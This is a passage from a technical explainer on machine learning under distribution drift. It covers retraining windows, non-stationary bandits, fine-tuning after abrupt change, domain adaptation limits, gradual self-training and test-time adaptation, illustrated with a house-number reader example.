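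*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) gives an upper bound on the error when the distribution of examples drifts. The bound first falls in proportion to d/t, where t is the number of examples so far, then levels off at a value proportional to the square root of the drift rate. After that, collecting more examples doesn't lower the bound.

Old examples can be harmless when only the inputs drift. Barve and Long also treat this case, with a fixed rule and noise-free labels, and show that any method that fits all its examples then learns successfully at the faster, square-root rate. A model that fits ten years of photographs also fits the latest year of them, so the old ones do no harm. New-style plates are close to this case, because a photograph of an old plate still has its correct label and a sufficiently flexible model can learn both styles, as the reader trained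 up to year 10 did. On the renumbered street, however, every photograph from before the change has the wrong label. The general formula is the same for both cases, so operators who know that only the inputs are changing can keep more data than the formula suggests.

### Choosing a window without knowing the drift rate

All these windows depend on D, which operators rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose the window from the data alone, without estimating D. Their procedure has four steps:

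1. Start with a window of r = 1, the latest example.
2. For every model in the class, compare its error rate on the latest r examples with its error rate on the latest 2r.
3. If the largest difference is at most four times a limit on the sampling error, double r and repeat.
4. Otherwise, stop and train on the latest r examples.

If the difference in step 2 is large, the distribution has changed at some point in the last 2r examples. If it is small, doubling the window can't add much more drift error than it removes in sampling error. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the result is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window, apart from a negligible logarithmic term.

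The method can also do better than a window based on a correct value of D. In one of their examples, the right answers for two small groups of inputs flip back and forth, so the distribution moves by D at almost every step but never gets further than D, a tiny distance, from where it ends. The classical calculation uses the total length of this path and so discards nearly all the data, while the doubling procedure can keep it.

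For a yes-or-no classifier, step 2 amounts to training a model on the latest 2r examples with half of the labels flipped. Finding the exact optimum is intractable for many kinds of model, which makes the result harder to use in a working system. Mazzetto and Upfal allow approximations, but this weakens the guarantee.

The constant factor is also large, since the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21. For d = 10 and 13,600 examples, that alone comes to 0.57. Suppose an abrupt change 5,000 examples ago altered models' error rates, with the largest change being 30 points. If √(d/r) is used as the sampling limit, the difference in step 2 never reaches the threshold, so the procedure uses all the old data. An engineer could lower the threshold, but the proof would then no longer apply.

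Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, replaces the fixed limit on sampling error with one calculated from the data. The algorithm handles a simpler task, estimating how often each value currently occurs, and doesn't need to know the possible values in advance. It would suit operators who want to know how common each house number is while developers are adding streets with numbers new to the town.

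### After an abrupt change

The window calculation assumes that yesterday's examples are nearly as good as today's. After an abrupt change, every earlier example comes from the old distribution, however recent. If the operators discard those examples, their sample restarts at zero on the day of the change. With d = 10, they need about 6,000 new examples to bring the sampling error back to 0.04. That takes 22 days if they label all 100,000 photographs a year, and six years if they label one in a hundred.

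Whether they should discard the old examples depends on the size of the change and on how many new ones they have. Suppose that 13,600 examples date from before the change. If the operators keep them all, the drift error is the old examples' share of the training set times the total variation distance across the change:

| New examples | New ones only | All, after a change of 0.05 | All, after a change of 0.60 |
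|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

After the large change, it is better to drop the old data at once, even though a model trained on 100 examples is poor. After the small one, the old data is worth keeping until about 2,100 new examples have arrived. So an operator who knows only that a change was abrupt can't tell whether to drop the old data. Like the formula, the table shows the worst case for old data. If contractors replace 60% of the plates, the old photographs are far less harmful than the last column suggests, because their labels are still right.

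A fixed sliding window drops old data slowly after an abrupt change. Even 50 days later, a window of 13,600 photographs still contains some taken before the change, even if the operators label every photograph.

### Counting switches and measuring total movement

In the window calculation, a few large jumps and many small steps can add up to the same total movement. Researchers who study non-stationary decision problems have worked out when the difference matters. Their standard setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Dynamic regret is the total reward lost compared with a player who always knows the current best option.

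Suppose a delivery firm owns two readers. For each of a million parcels it uses one of them, then learns whether that reader was right. Reader A starts at 98% accuracy and ends at 70%, while reader B stays at 90%. A's decline can be sudden or slow:

| Measure of change | A declines overnight | A declines parcel by parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes in accuracy | 1 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Number of changes of best reader | 1 | 1 |
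| Total movement in accuracy | 0.28 | 0.28 |

*Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) studies a related problem with a continuous range of options. It also treats the number of switches, the path length of the best choices and the movement of the losses as separate constraints. It calls the movement of the losses "total variation", meaning a sum over time, not the total variation distance between two distributions.

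*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) limits how much the rewards can change in total, whether they change continuously, in discrete shocks or at a varying pace. If the limit is B over T rounds, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of the order of B^(1/3) · T^(2/3), a result that *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) recounts and extends. Dividing by T gives an average regret per round of the order of (B/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average change allowed per round. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) quotes the same cube root for problems with a limit on the drift in each round. This is the same rate as in the window calculation, although the firm sees less than operators with labelled photographs, who can check every candidate model against every label.

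For the two readers, the movement budget gives a regret of about 6,500 parcels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Counting how often the best option changes gives a lower figure. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) presents a method whose regret is on the order of √(KT(S + 1)), where K is the number of options and S is the number of times the best one changes. With K = 2 and S = 1, this is 2,000 parcels, whether A declined overnight or slowly. If the same formula counted every change in accuracy, the slow decline would give a figure above a million, which would guarantee nothing.

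The movement budget gives the higher figure because it allows for the case where the two readers keep overtaking each other by narrow margins. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) goes further and counts only shifts that meet its definition of significant, which gives rates that are always faster than the best rates based on total movement. A long, slow decline does the firm little extra harm as long as the same reader remains the better choice.

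Smooth change is also easier to follow than jagged change. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) proves that if the speed of change varies gradually, regret over T rounds can be held to the order of T^(3/5) instead of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4,000 instead of 10,000. As the change gets smoother, the lower limit on regret approaches √T, or 1,000 in this example, which is the rate when nothing changes.

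How a method forgets seems to matter less. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, analysed periodic restarts, sliding windows and discounts that give old rewards less and less weight. All three reach the best possible order of regret under a movement budget. These are worst-case results, so one method may still do much better than the others on a particular problem.

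### Continuing from the old model or starting afresh

Operators who retrain must also decide whether to keep the old model's parameters. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, an extreme change calls for new labels and training from scratch, but such changes are rare. The book usually advises keeping the existing parameters and running a few more training steps on new data, which engineers call fine-tuning. Webb and colleagues suggest starting afresh after a major abrupt change. Both recommendations are plausible, but neither source reports a test of the alternative.

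Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024), in *Seq-to-Final*, built a benchmark that provides one. They altered the small pictures of CIFAR-10 in three steps to make a sequence of four periods, with 20,000 images in all, of which 4,000 came from the last period. The goal was accuracy in the last period only. The alterations included rotation, added noise, a red tint and a "label flip", which gives every class another class's name. For one sequence they used a related collection, CIFAR-100, and replaced the kinds of object within each class. Another came from real yearbook portraits, divided by decade. These are average accuracies over 12 network designs:

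| Sequence | Last period only | All periods pooled | Earlier periods pooled, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned period by period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, label flip, rotation | 54% | 51% | 58% | 59% |
| Rotation, noise, label flip | 54% | 19% | 61% | 61% |
| Three rotations that depend on the class | 59% | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Three red tints | 55% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| Three changes of subclass | 40% | 48% | 51% | 53% |
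| Yearbook portraits | 82% | 86% | 89% | 94% |

The label flip in the second sequence is an extreme case of concept shift. Pooling did very badly because four fifths of the training images had the old names. Training from scratch on the last period's 4,000 images scored 54%, while fine-tuning a model trained on the old names scored 61%. Fine-tuning reached 64% when Ji and colleagues first retrained only the layer nearest the output and then the whole network. The images themselves did not change when the labels flipped, so the old model could already tell the classes apart and only had to learn their new names.

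This evidence favours fine-tuning, even after an abrupt change, when Webb and colleagues would start again. Their advice treats discarding the old data and discarding the old model as one decision. After the label flip, it was better to leave the old data out of the final stage of training but keep what the model had learned from it. The window formula doesn't account for this effect because it assumes that every retraining starts from scratch. With many more new images, a model trained from scratch would probably catch up. A network trained on 20,000 images from the last period alone reached 66% in that sequence.

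Ji and colleagues also tested whether the order of past periods helps. Seven methods used it, for example by fine-tuning on each period in turn or by training linked models for all periods together. None improved on the best methods that pooled the past and then adapted to the last period. The result is less clear for the portraits, where fine-tuning period by period scored 94%, five points above plain pooling and fine-tuning. This counts as a tie only because a variant that ignored the order reached 93%, and Ji and colleagues treat gaps of up to two points as too small to matter. The linked models scored between 65% and 68% on the portraits, well below a model that had never seen the earlier decades.

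The benchmark is also a poor test of gradual drift. It assumes that the distribution stays fixed within each period and changes only at the boundaries, so its artificial sequences are short series of abrupt changes. The portraits are the only sequence that drifted naturally, and also the one where a simple method seemed to benefit most from the order of the data.

### Scheduled and triggered retraining

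Retraining on a schedule suits gradual drift, because the operators can predict roughly how much accuracy they lose by waiting. In the town where the house-number reader's error rate climbs by 0.84 points a year, suppose that each retraining brings it back to 2%. If the operators retrain every τ years, the reader makes on average 420τ extra mistakes a year. If one retraining costs as much as c mistakes, the total yearly cost is

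420τ + c/τ

which is lowest at τ = √(c/420). With c at 1,000, the best interval is about 18 months, at a cost equal to 1,300 mistakes a year. Retraining every year would cost 1,420 and every three years 1,590, so a rough schedule is good enough.

The same schedule works badly when the change is abrupt. If contractors put new-style plates on 60% of the houses, the reader makes 16,800 extra mistakes a year until someone replaces it. With yearly retraining, the average wait is six months, so the reader makes an average of 8,400 extra mistakes. Here a quick alarm from a detector such as CUSUM helps far more than retraining more often.

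But an alarm shouldn't immediately lead to retraining on the usual window. A month after the contractors finish, only one in 36 photographs in a three-year window was taken after the change. The hospital models that Nestor and colleagues retrained every year had a similar problem after the record system changed.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares retraining policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. Rahman and Tabassum trained a model on loans from before 2010 to predict which borrowers would default, then simulated nine years of use under four policies. In the table, recalibration means adjusting the model's probabilities without changing its ranking of borrowers. They set the cost of each retraining at 5 units and of each recalibration at 1.

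| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Act only when drift crosses a threshold | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. It achieved about 62% of the gain in AUC from yearly retraining for 27% of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum also report that it gave the steadiest performance from year to year. But steadiness by itself is a doubtful goal, since a model that guesses at random every year is also steady. The confidence intervals for this measure also overlap, and the interval for the model without updates doesn't contain that model's measured value, probably because the resampling breaks up the order of the years.

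The simulation also gives the updated models advantages that a real lender wouldn't have. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds after seeing how a range of settings performed over the same nine years, so the triggered policy had the benefit of hindsight. The yearly policy trains its 2015 model on loans issued up to the end of 2014, but a lender couldn't know by then which of December's borrowers would default. A realistic delay in learning outcomes would hurt yearly retraining most, because it depends on the newest outcomes every year. It would also delay the trigger, which relies on those outcomes to detect a fall in performance.

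The costs are assumptions too. The five-to-one ratio stands for computing, validation and approval, and Rahman and Tabassum acknowledge that real costs depend on the organisation. If a retraining cost no more than a recalibration, yearly retraining would cost 9 units and the triggered policy 3, and many lenders would pay the difference for the higher AUC. The study shows how to compare policies, but it can't establish which is better from one set of loans and one set of assumed costs.

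### Why every update needs a new test

The work of retraining includes testing the new model. Retraining changes which cases the model gets wrong, so neither the old test score nor the total variation bound applies to the new model. For example, if a team had pooled all its labelled data after the label flip in the benchmark of Ji and colleagues and released the result untested, its model would have been far worse than one trained on the new images alone.

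A higher average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. Suppose retraining raises the house-number reader's accuracy from 95% to 96.5%. The new version might correct the old one's errors on 2.5% of all photographs and introduce errors on another 1%. At 100,000 photographs a year, that is 1,000 new mistakes, perhaps all on one estate where no parcel had gone astray before. To find them, the operators have to run both versions on the same photographs and check those where the two disagree.

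Other parts of the system may depend on how the old model behaves. If the delivery firm sends every photograph with a confidence below 90% to a human reader, a new model with generally lower confidence could double the human readers' work even if it made no more errors. Rahman and Tabassum describe a similar problem in lending, where a sharp shift in a model's scores may force risk committees and regulators to approve new cut-offs.

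The newest data are also needed for both testing and training. A fair test needs recent photographs that the model has not seen, but the model would learn most from those same photographs. If the operators hold back the latest month for testing, the model they release is a month out of date, and if they then retrain on that month too, they release a model they haven't tested. Under the plates' gradual drift, holding back the month makes sense because it lowers accuracy by only about 0.07 percentage points. A month after an abrupt change, however, that month is all the relevant data they have, so they must divide it between training and testing. A test set of 1,000 photographs would measure an accuracy near 90% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

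## Adapting a model without new labels

To retrain a model on recent photographs, someone has to type in the correct answers. The photographs themselves take no extra work to collect, because the house-number reader receives them in normal use. Many methods therefore try to adapt a model using only the old labelled examples and the new unlabelled ones. Each method assumes something about how the old and new data are related, and unlabelled data alone can't confirm that assumption.

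Suppose a new typeface contains a sign that appears on no old plate. The sign is an ornate 1 in one town and an ornate 7 in another. The towns produce identical photographs and share the same labelled old plates, so any method that uses no new labels will produce the same reader for both. A reader that takes the sign for a 1 is always wrong about it in the second town, and one that picks 1 or 7 at random is wrong half the time in each. Any reader's error rates on the sign in the two towns add up to at least 100%.

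### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of argument into theorems about yes-or-no questions. They considered three assumptions:

- the old and new inputs are similar, so the distance d_HΔH is small;
- some single model does well on both the old and the new data, so λ is small;
- the shift is a covariate shift, so the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

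The bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* shows that the first two properties are enough together. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift can't replace either one. For any learning method and any number of examples, they construct a case that has covariate shift but only one of the other two properties. In that case, the method has at least an even chance of producing a model that is wrong at least half the time, even though a good model exists.

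Covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it sounds, because it doesn't restrict the labels of inputs that never occurred in training. The ornate sign satisfies it in both towns, because no old plate is inconsistent with either reading. Strictly speaking, the same is true of almost every new photograph, since photographs hardly ever repeat pixel for pixel.

In one of the paper's examples, the training inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number, all with the answer 0, and the inputs in use are the even multiples, all with the answer 1. No input has two answers, so covariate shift holds, yet a model that copies the answers of neighbouring training inputs is always wrong. Real data are rarely arranged this way, but operators who rely on covariate shift are usually also assuming that similar photographs have similar answers.

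Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some of their settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data provably helps.

### Importance weighting and its limits

If covariate shift holds and every kind of new input also occurred in training, operators can correct for the change by weighting the old examples. With P₀ for the training distribution and P_t for the current one, the weight of an input x is

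w(x) = P_t(x) / P₀(x)

An example that is now three times as common gets three times the weight in training. The weighted average error on the old data then equals the average error on the new data, because P₀(x) · w(x) = P_t(x).

Suppose 5% of 10,000 training photographs show new-style plates, and 30% of current photographs do. Dividing each style's current share by its training share gives every new-style photograph a weight of 6 and every old-style one a weight of about 0.74. The result now depends heavily on only 500 photographs. By the standard formula (Σw)² / Σw², the weighted set is equivalent to about 4,300 unweighted photographs. If only ten of the 10,000 had shown new-style plates, each of those would have a weight of 300, and the whole set would be equivalent to about 110. The plate reader's training data contains no new-style plates, so calculating their weight would mean dividing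 by zero.

Weights can also become extreme when the inputs have many features. If a photograph has 20 independent features, and each is twice as common in the new data as in the old, the photograph's weight is about a million.

Weighting can also do harm if the correct answers have changed. In a pair of examples from Ben-David and colleagues, with specific numbers added here, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9. The model can only choose a cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. The best cut-off for the training data is 0.7, which is wrong only about the top tenth. Once the model is in use, all inputs fall in that top tenth, so weighted training moves the cut-off to 1. This cuts the error rate from 100% to zero if the answers there are still "yes", but raises it from zero to 100% if they have become "no".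 The old labels and the new inputs are identical in both cases.

Label shift allows a different correction, because the reader's rate of mistakes on each kind of number stays the same. For example, the reader might report three digits for 96% of three-digit numbers and 2% of the others. If 25.5% of its recent answers have three digits, the true share p satisfies 0.96p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.255, so p is 25%. The operators can then weight the old examples by their labels. If the photographs of each number have also changed, the calculation gives a wrong share without warning.

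Another popular approach is to train a network so that its internal features look alike for old and new photographs. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a counterexample in which the features match and the error on old data is small, but the model still fails on the new data. For house numbers, such a network could match the new 3s with the old 8s and the new 8s with the old 3s. The two sets of features would look the same, but the network would read the new 3s as 8s and the new 8s as 3s.

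### Gradual self-training

Gradual drift can make adaptation easier, because the data collected along the way link the old distribution to the new one. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proposed a simple way to use them:

1. Train a model on the old labelled examples.
2. Use the current model to label the next batch of unlabelled examples, which differs only slightly from the last.
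3. Train a new model on those labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later batch.

Take a typeface whose strokes get thinner every year, and a very simple model that tells 3s from 8s by how much of the digit's box is dark. At launch, 3s cover 28–32% of the box and 8s cover 38–42%, spread evenly within those ranges, and the model puts its cut-off halfway, at 35%. Each year both digits lose two percentage points. (These figures are invented too.)

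| Year | 3s | 8s | 8s misread with the launch cut-off | Cut-off after yearly self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28–32% | 38–42% | 0% | 35% |
| 1 | 26–30% | 36–40% | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | 24–28% | 34–38% | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 22–26% | 32–36% | 75% | 29% |
| 5 | 18–22% | 28–32% | 100% | 25% |

In year 1, the launch model still labels every digit correctly, so a new model trained on its labels can move the cut-off to the middle of the new gap, at 33%. That model labels every digit correctly in year 2, and the process can repeat each year. If the operators wait until year 5 and self-train directly, the launch model labels every digit a 3, and the new model learns to do the same. Importance weighting would also fail, because all the training digits that were 28–32% dark were 3s. This is a concept shift for a model whose only input is darkness, but stepwise adaptation can follow it without new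 labels.

### When the steps are small enough

The example meets two conditions in the theory of Kumar and colleagues. First, no digit may move further between batches than the margin, which is the distance from the cut-off to the nearest digit. Here the margin is three points and the step is two. Second, at every stage some model of the chosen kind must be able to tell the classes apart with that margin. If the thinning made 3s and 8s overlap, the labels would start to go wrong however small the steps were. The proof also assumes that the share of each class stays the same.

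When the model already makes some mistakes, their guarantee for one step is

next loss ≤ 2 / (1 − step/margin) × current loss + best possible loss + sampling error

"Loss" here counts barely correct predictions as well as mistakes, so it is at least as high as the error rate. With a step of two thirds of the margin, the multiplier is 6, and it is never below 2. Even with a multiplier of 2 and the other terms at zero, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.1% to grow to 51% in nine steps, because each new model learns the previous one's mistakes as if they were correct answers and can add its own.

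Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss at least doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%, so the exponential growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. Self-training can do harm even when the data hasn't changed, although the loss then grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds. But a perfect model with unlimited data stays perfect under these conditions.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the repeated multiplication with a sum. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound after T steps is

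final error ≤ initial error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

Here Δ is the average distance between successive batches, measured by how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into the next, and n is the number of examples in each batch. TΔ is therefore the path length. The bound grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. For a fixed path, more steps add sampling error through T/√n but reduce the last term, which suggests there is a best number of steps. In the paper's experiments on four data sets, the error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

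The newer bound is better for long sequences, but it doesn't show that self-training beats leaving the model alone. Wang and colleagues prove that their distance limits how much an unchanged model's error can rise, much as total variation distance does. Leaving the model alone therefore has a guarantee of the same form, without the sampling terms. The older theory does show an advantage for self-training in cases, like the thinning digits, where the unchanged model fails completely. Experiments are needed to find out how often real data resemble those cases.

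### Rotated digits and yearbook portraits

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on rotated MNIST digits. The labelled images were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the unlabelled ones by gradually increasing angles, and the test images by 55 to 60 degrees. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model couldn't follow a single digit as it turned. They also used the yearbook portraits, with 2,000 labelled images from 1905 to 1935, 14,000 unlabelled images up to 1969, and 2,000 target images from 1969 to 1973.

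| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Pooling the unlabelled digits raised accuracy by only six points, so almost all of the gain came from the order of the batches. The gain on the portraits was smaller. The model scored about 98% on unseen portraits from its own period, so gradual self-training recovered less than 40% of the lost accuracy. Some of the rest may be impossible for any method to recover, because portraits from around 1970 seem harder to classify.

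Both regularisation and definite labels were essential to the training. Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Without it, training need not change the old model, which already fits its own labels perfectly. Definite labels, such as "3", are needed instead of probabilities, such as "80% likely to be a 3", because the old model also reproduces its own probabilities perfectly. In a separate run with both regularisation and definite labels, accuracy on the rotated digits was 84%. It fell to 46% without regularisation and to 44% with probabilities as labels. Regularisation was still needed when there were more images.

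### Why a mixture of old and new plates doesn't help

Kumar and colleagues also changed the intermediate batches to contain no intermediate angles. The first batch was 5% fully rotated digits and 95% nearly upright ones, the next was 10% and 90%, and so on. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5% accuracy, no better than adapting directly to the target. The total variation distance between successive batches was small, but each replaced digit had turned by about 55 degrees at once.

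The gradual replacement of house plates has the same structure, because no photograph shows a plate halfway between the old and new styles. In the first year, the plate-reading model misreads 30% of the new-style plates, and self-training would train the next version on those mistakes. The next version could still improve if the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones, but replacing the plates slowly wouldn't help it.

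Fading paint is a better candidate for gradual self-training because each plate changes only slightly from year to year, even though fading shifts the distribution faster as measured by total variation distance.

If no intermediate data exist, a team could try to make some. Wang and colleagues list earlier methods that generate intermediate examples, put undated batches in order, or ask people to label a few well-chosen cases. A follow-up, *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), argues that constructed batches should stay close to the shortest path between the old and new data. But a program that blends old plates into new ones must first match old digits to new ones. If it pairs an old 1 with a new 7, the label "1" is carried through the blended images to the 7.

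### Tent and adaptation during use

Test-time adaptation updates a model while it works, one small batch at a time, without the original training data. The best-known method, Tent, changes only a network's batch-normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals within a steady range. For a signal z, such a layer computes

γ · (z − m) / σ + β

Normally m and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation in training, and γ and β are parameters that the network has learned. Tent recalculates m and σ from each new batch, which can correct for a general change such as darker photographs. It also adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the network's answers:

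entropy = −Σ p · log p

The sum is over the probabilities p that the network gives to the possible answers. Two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.61, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. The updates lower the entropy, so they make the network more confident in answers it already favours. This helps if most of those answers are right, but the entropy doesn't depend on whether they are. A network that gives the same answer to every photograph with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

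Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested what happens in long runs. They made streams of 7.5 million photographs from ImageNet with artificial damage, such as blur or noise, in which one kind of damage slowly gives way to another. They adjusted the severity so that an unadapted network's accuracy stayed roughly constant within a stream, and say that a method has collapsed if its accuracy falls below that network's. These are the average accuracies for ResNet-50:

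| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculating m and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive images) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA plus a penalty for moving far from the original parameters) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (ETA plus regular resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

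Tent did far worse than its recalculation of m and σ did alone, so the loss of accuracy came from training the network on its own predictions. RDumb returns the network to its original parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, and it had the highest accuracy at every level. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts to a new kind of image damage within about 200 batches. EATA avoided collapse with ResNet-50 but not with a vision transformer, where its accuracy on the medium level was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

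Press and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of collapse. In a small theoretical model, the same method could settle at high accuracy or improve at first and then collapse, depending on the noise in the data. The network's parameters kept growing during adaptation, but in the real experiment they grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

### Resets and frozen teachers in 2026

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, improved on fixed resets and found that many methods published up to 2025 still collapse on the hard level. Even EATA scored only 0.8% in their tests, compared with 8.7% in tests by Press and colleagues, so its protection against collapse seems to depend on details of the setup.

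Lim and colleagues' method resets a network only when its answers become more concentrated on a few classes than they recently were. It resets the layers nearest the output first, and resets more layers when the concentration is greater. They added it to ROID, a method that continually mixes some of the original parameters back in. Accuracy on the hard level was 12.5% for ROID alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with their method. When they made the damage change at irregular intervals, the figures were 16.5%, 16.0% and 21.6%, so fixed resets no longer helped. They chose their settings on a small part of a hard-level stream, which may favour their method slightly.

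Many other methods use two copies of the network, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies the labels. After each update, the teacher typically becomes 99.9% of its old self and 0.1% of the student. This averaging was meant to prevent collapse, but the original parameters make up only 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that averaging only postpones collapse. With one training objective, accuracy on damaged ImageNet photographs was 27.3% over a single sequence but 7.9% when they repeated the sequence 20 times. With a teacher whose parameters never changed, accuracy was 28.8% over a single sequence and 31.3% with the repetitions. Without adaptation, it was 18.0%.

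A frozen teacher can also make a network less accurate. It lowered the accuracy of one method, CoTTA, from 52.8% to 35.4% on the same repeated photographs. Across five long tests with batches of 64, RDumb still had the best average accuracy, at 53.3%. With batches of ten, it scored 46.2%, behind the best frozen-teacher method at 48.8%.

Resets and frozen teachers both tie a network to its launch parameters. This suits the streams of Press and colleagues, where the kind of damage varies but the original network doesn't get steadily worse, but it wouldn't suit the thinning typeface. By year 4 the launch model reads every 8 as a 3, so a reset would undo four years of successful adaptation, and self-training couldn't recover without going through the intermediate years again. Gradual self-training can follow such a drift only by moving away from the launch model, which also lets errors accumulate.

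The operators can't reliably tell from unlabelled photographs whether an adapting reader is following the drift or collapsing, because its confidence may rise in both cases. But a collapse as severe as Tent's would be obvious from 100 labelled photographs. If the operators also run the launch version on those photographs, they can see whether adaptation is helping.
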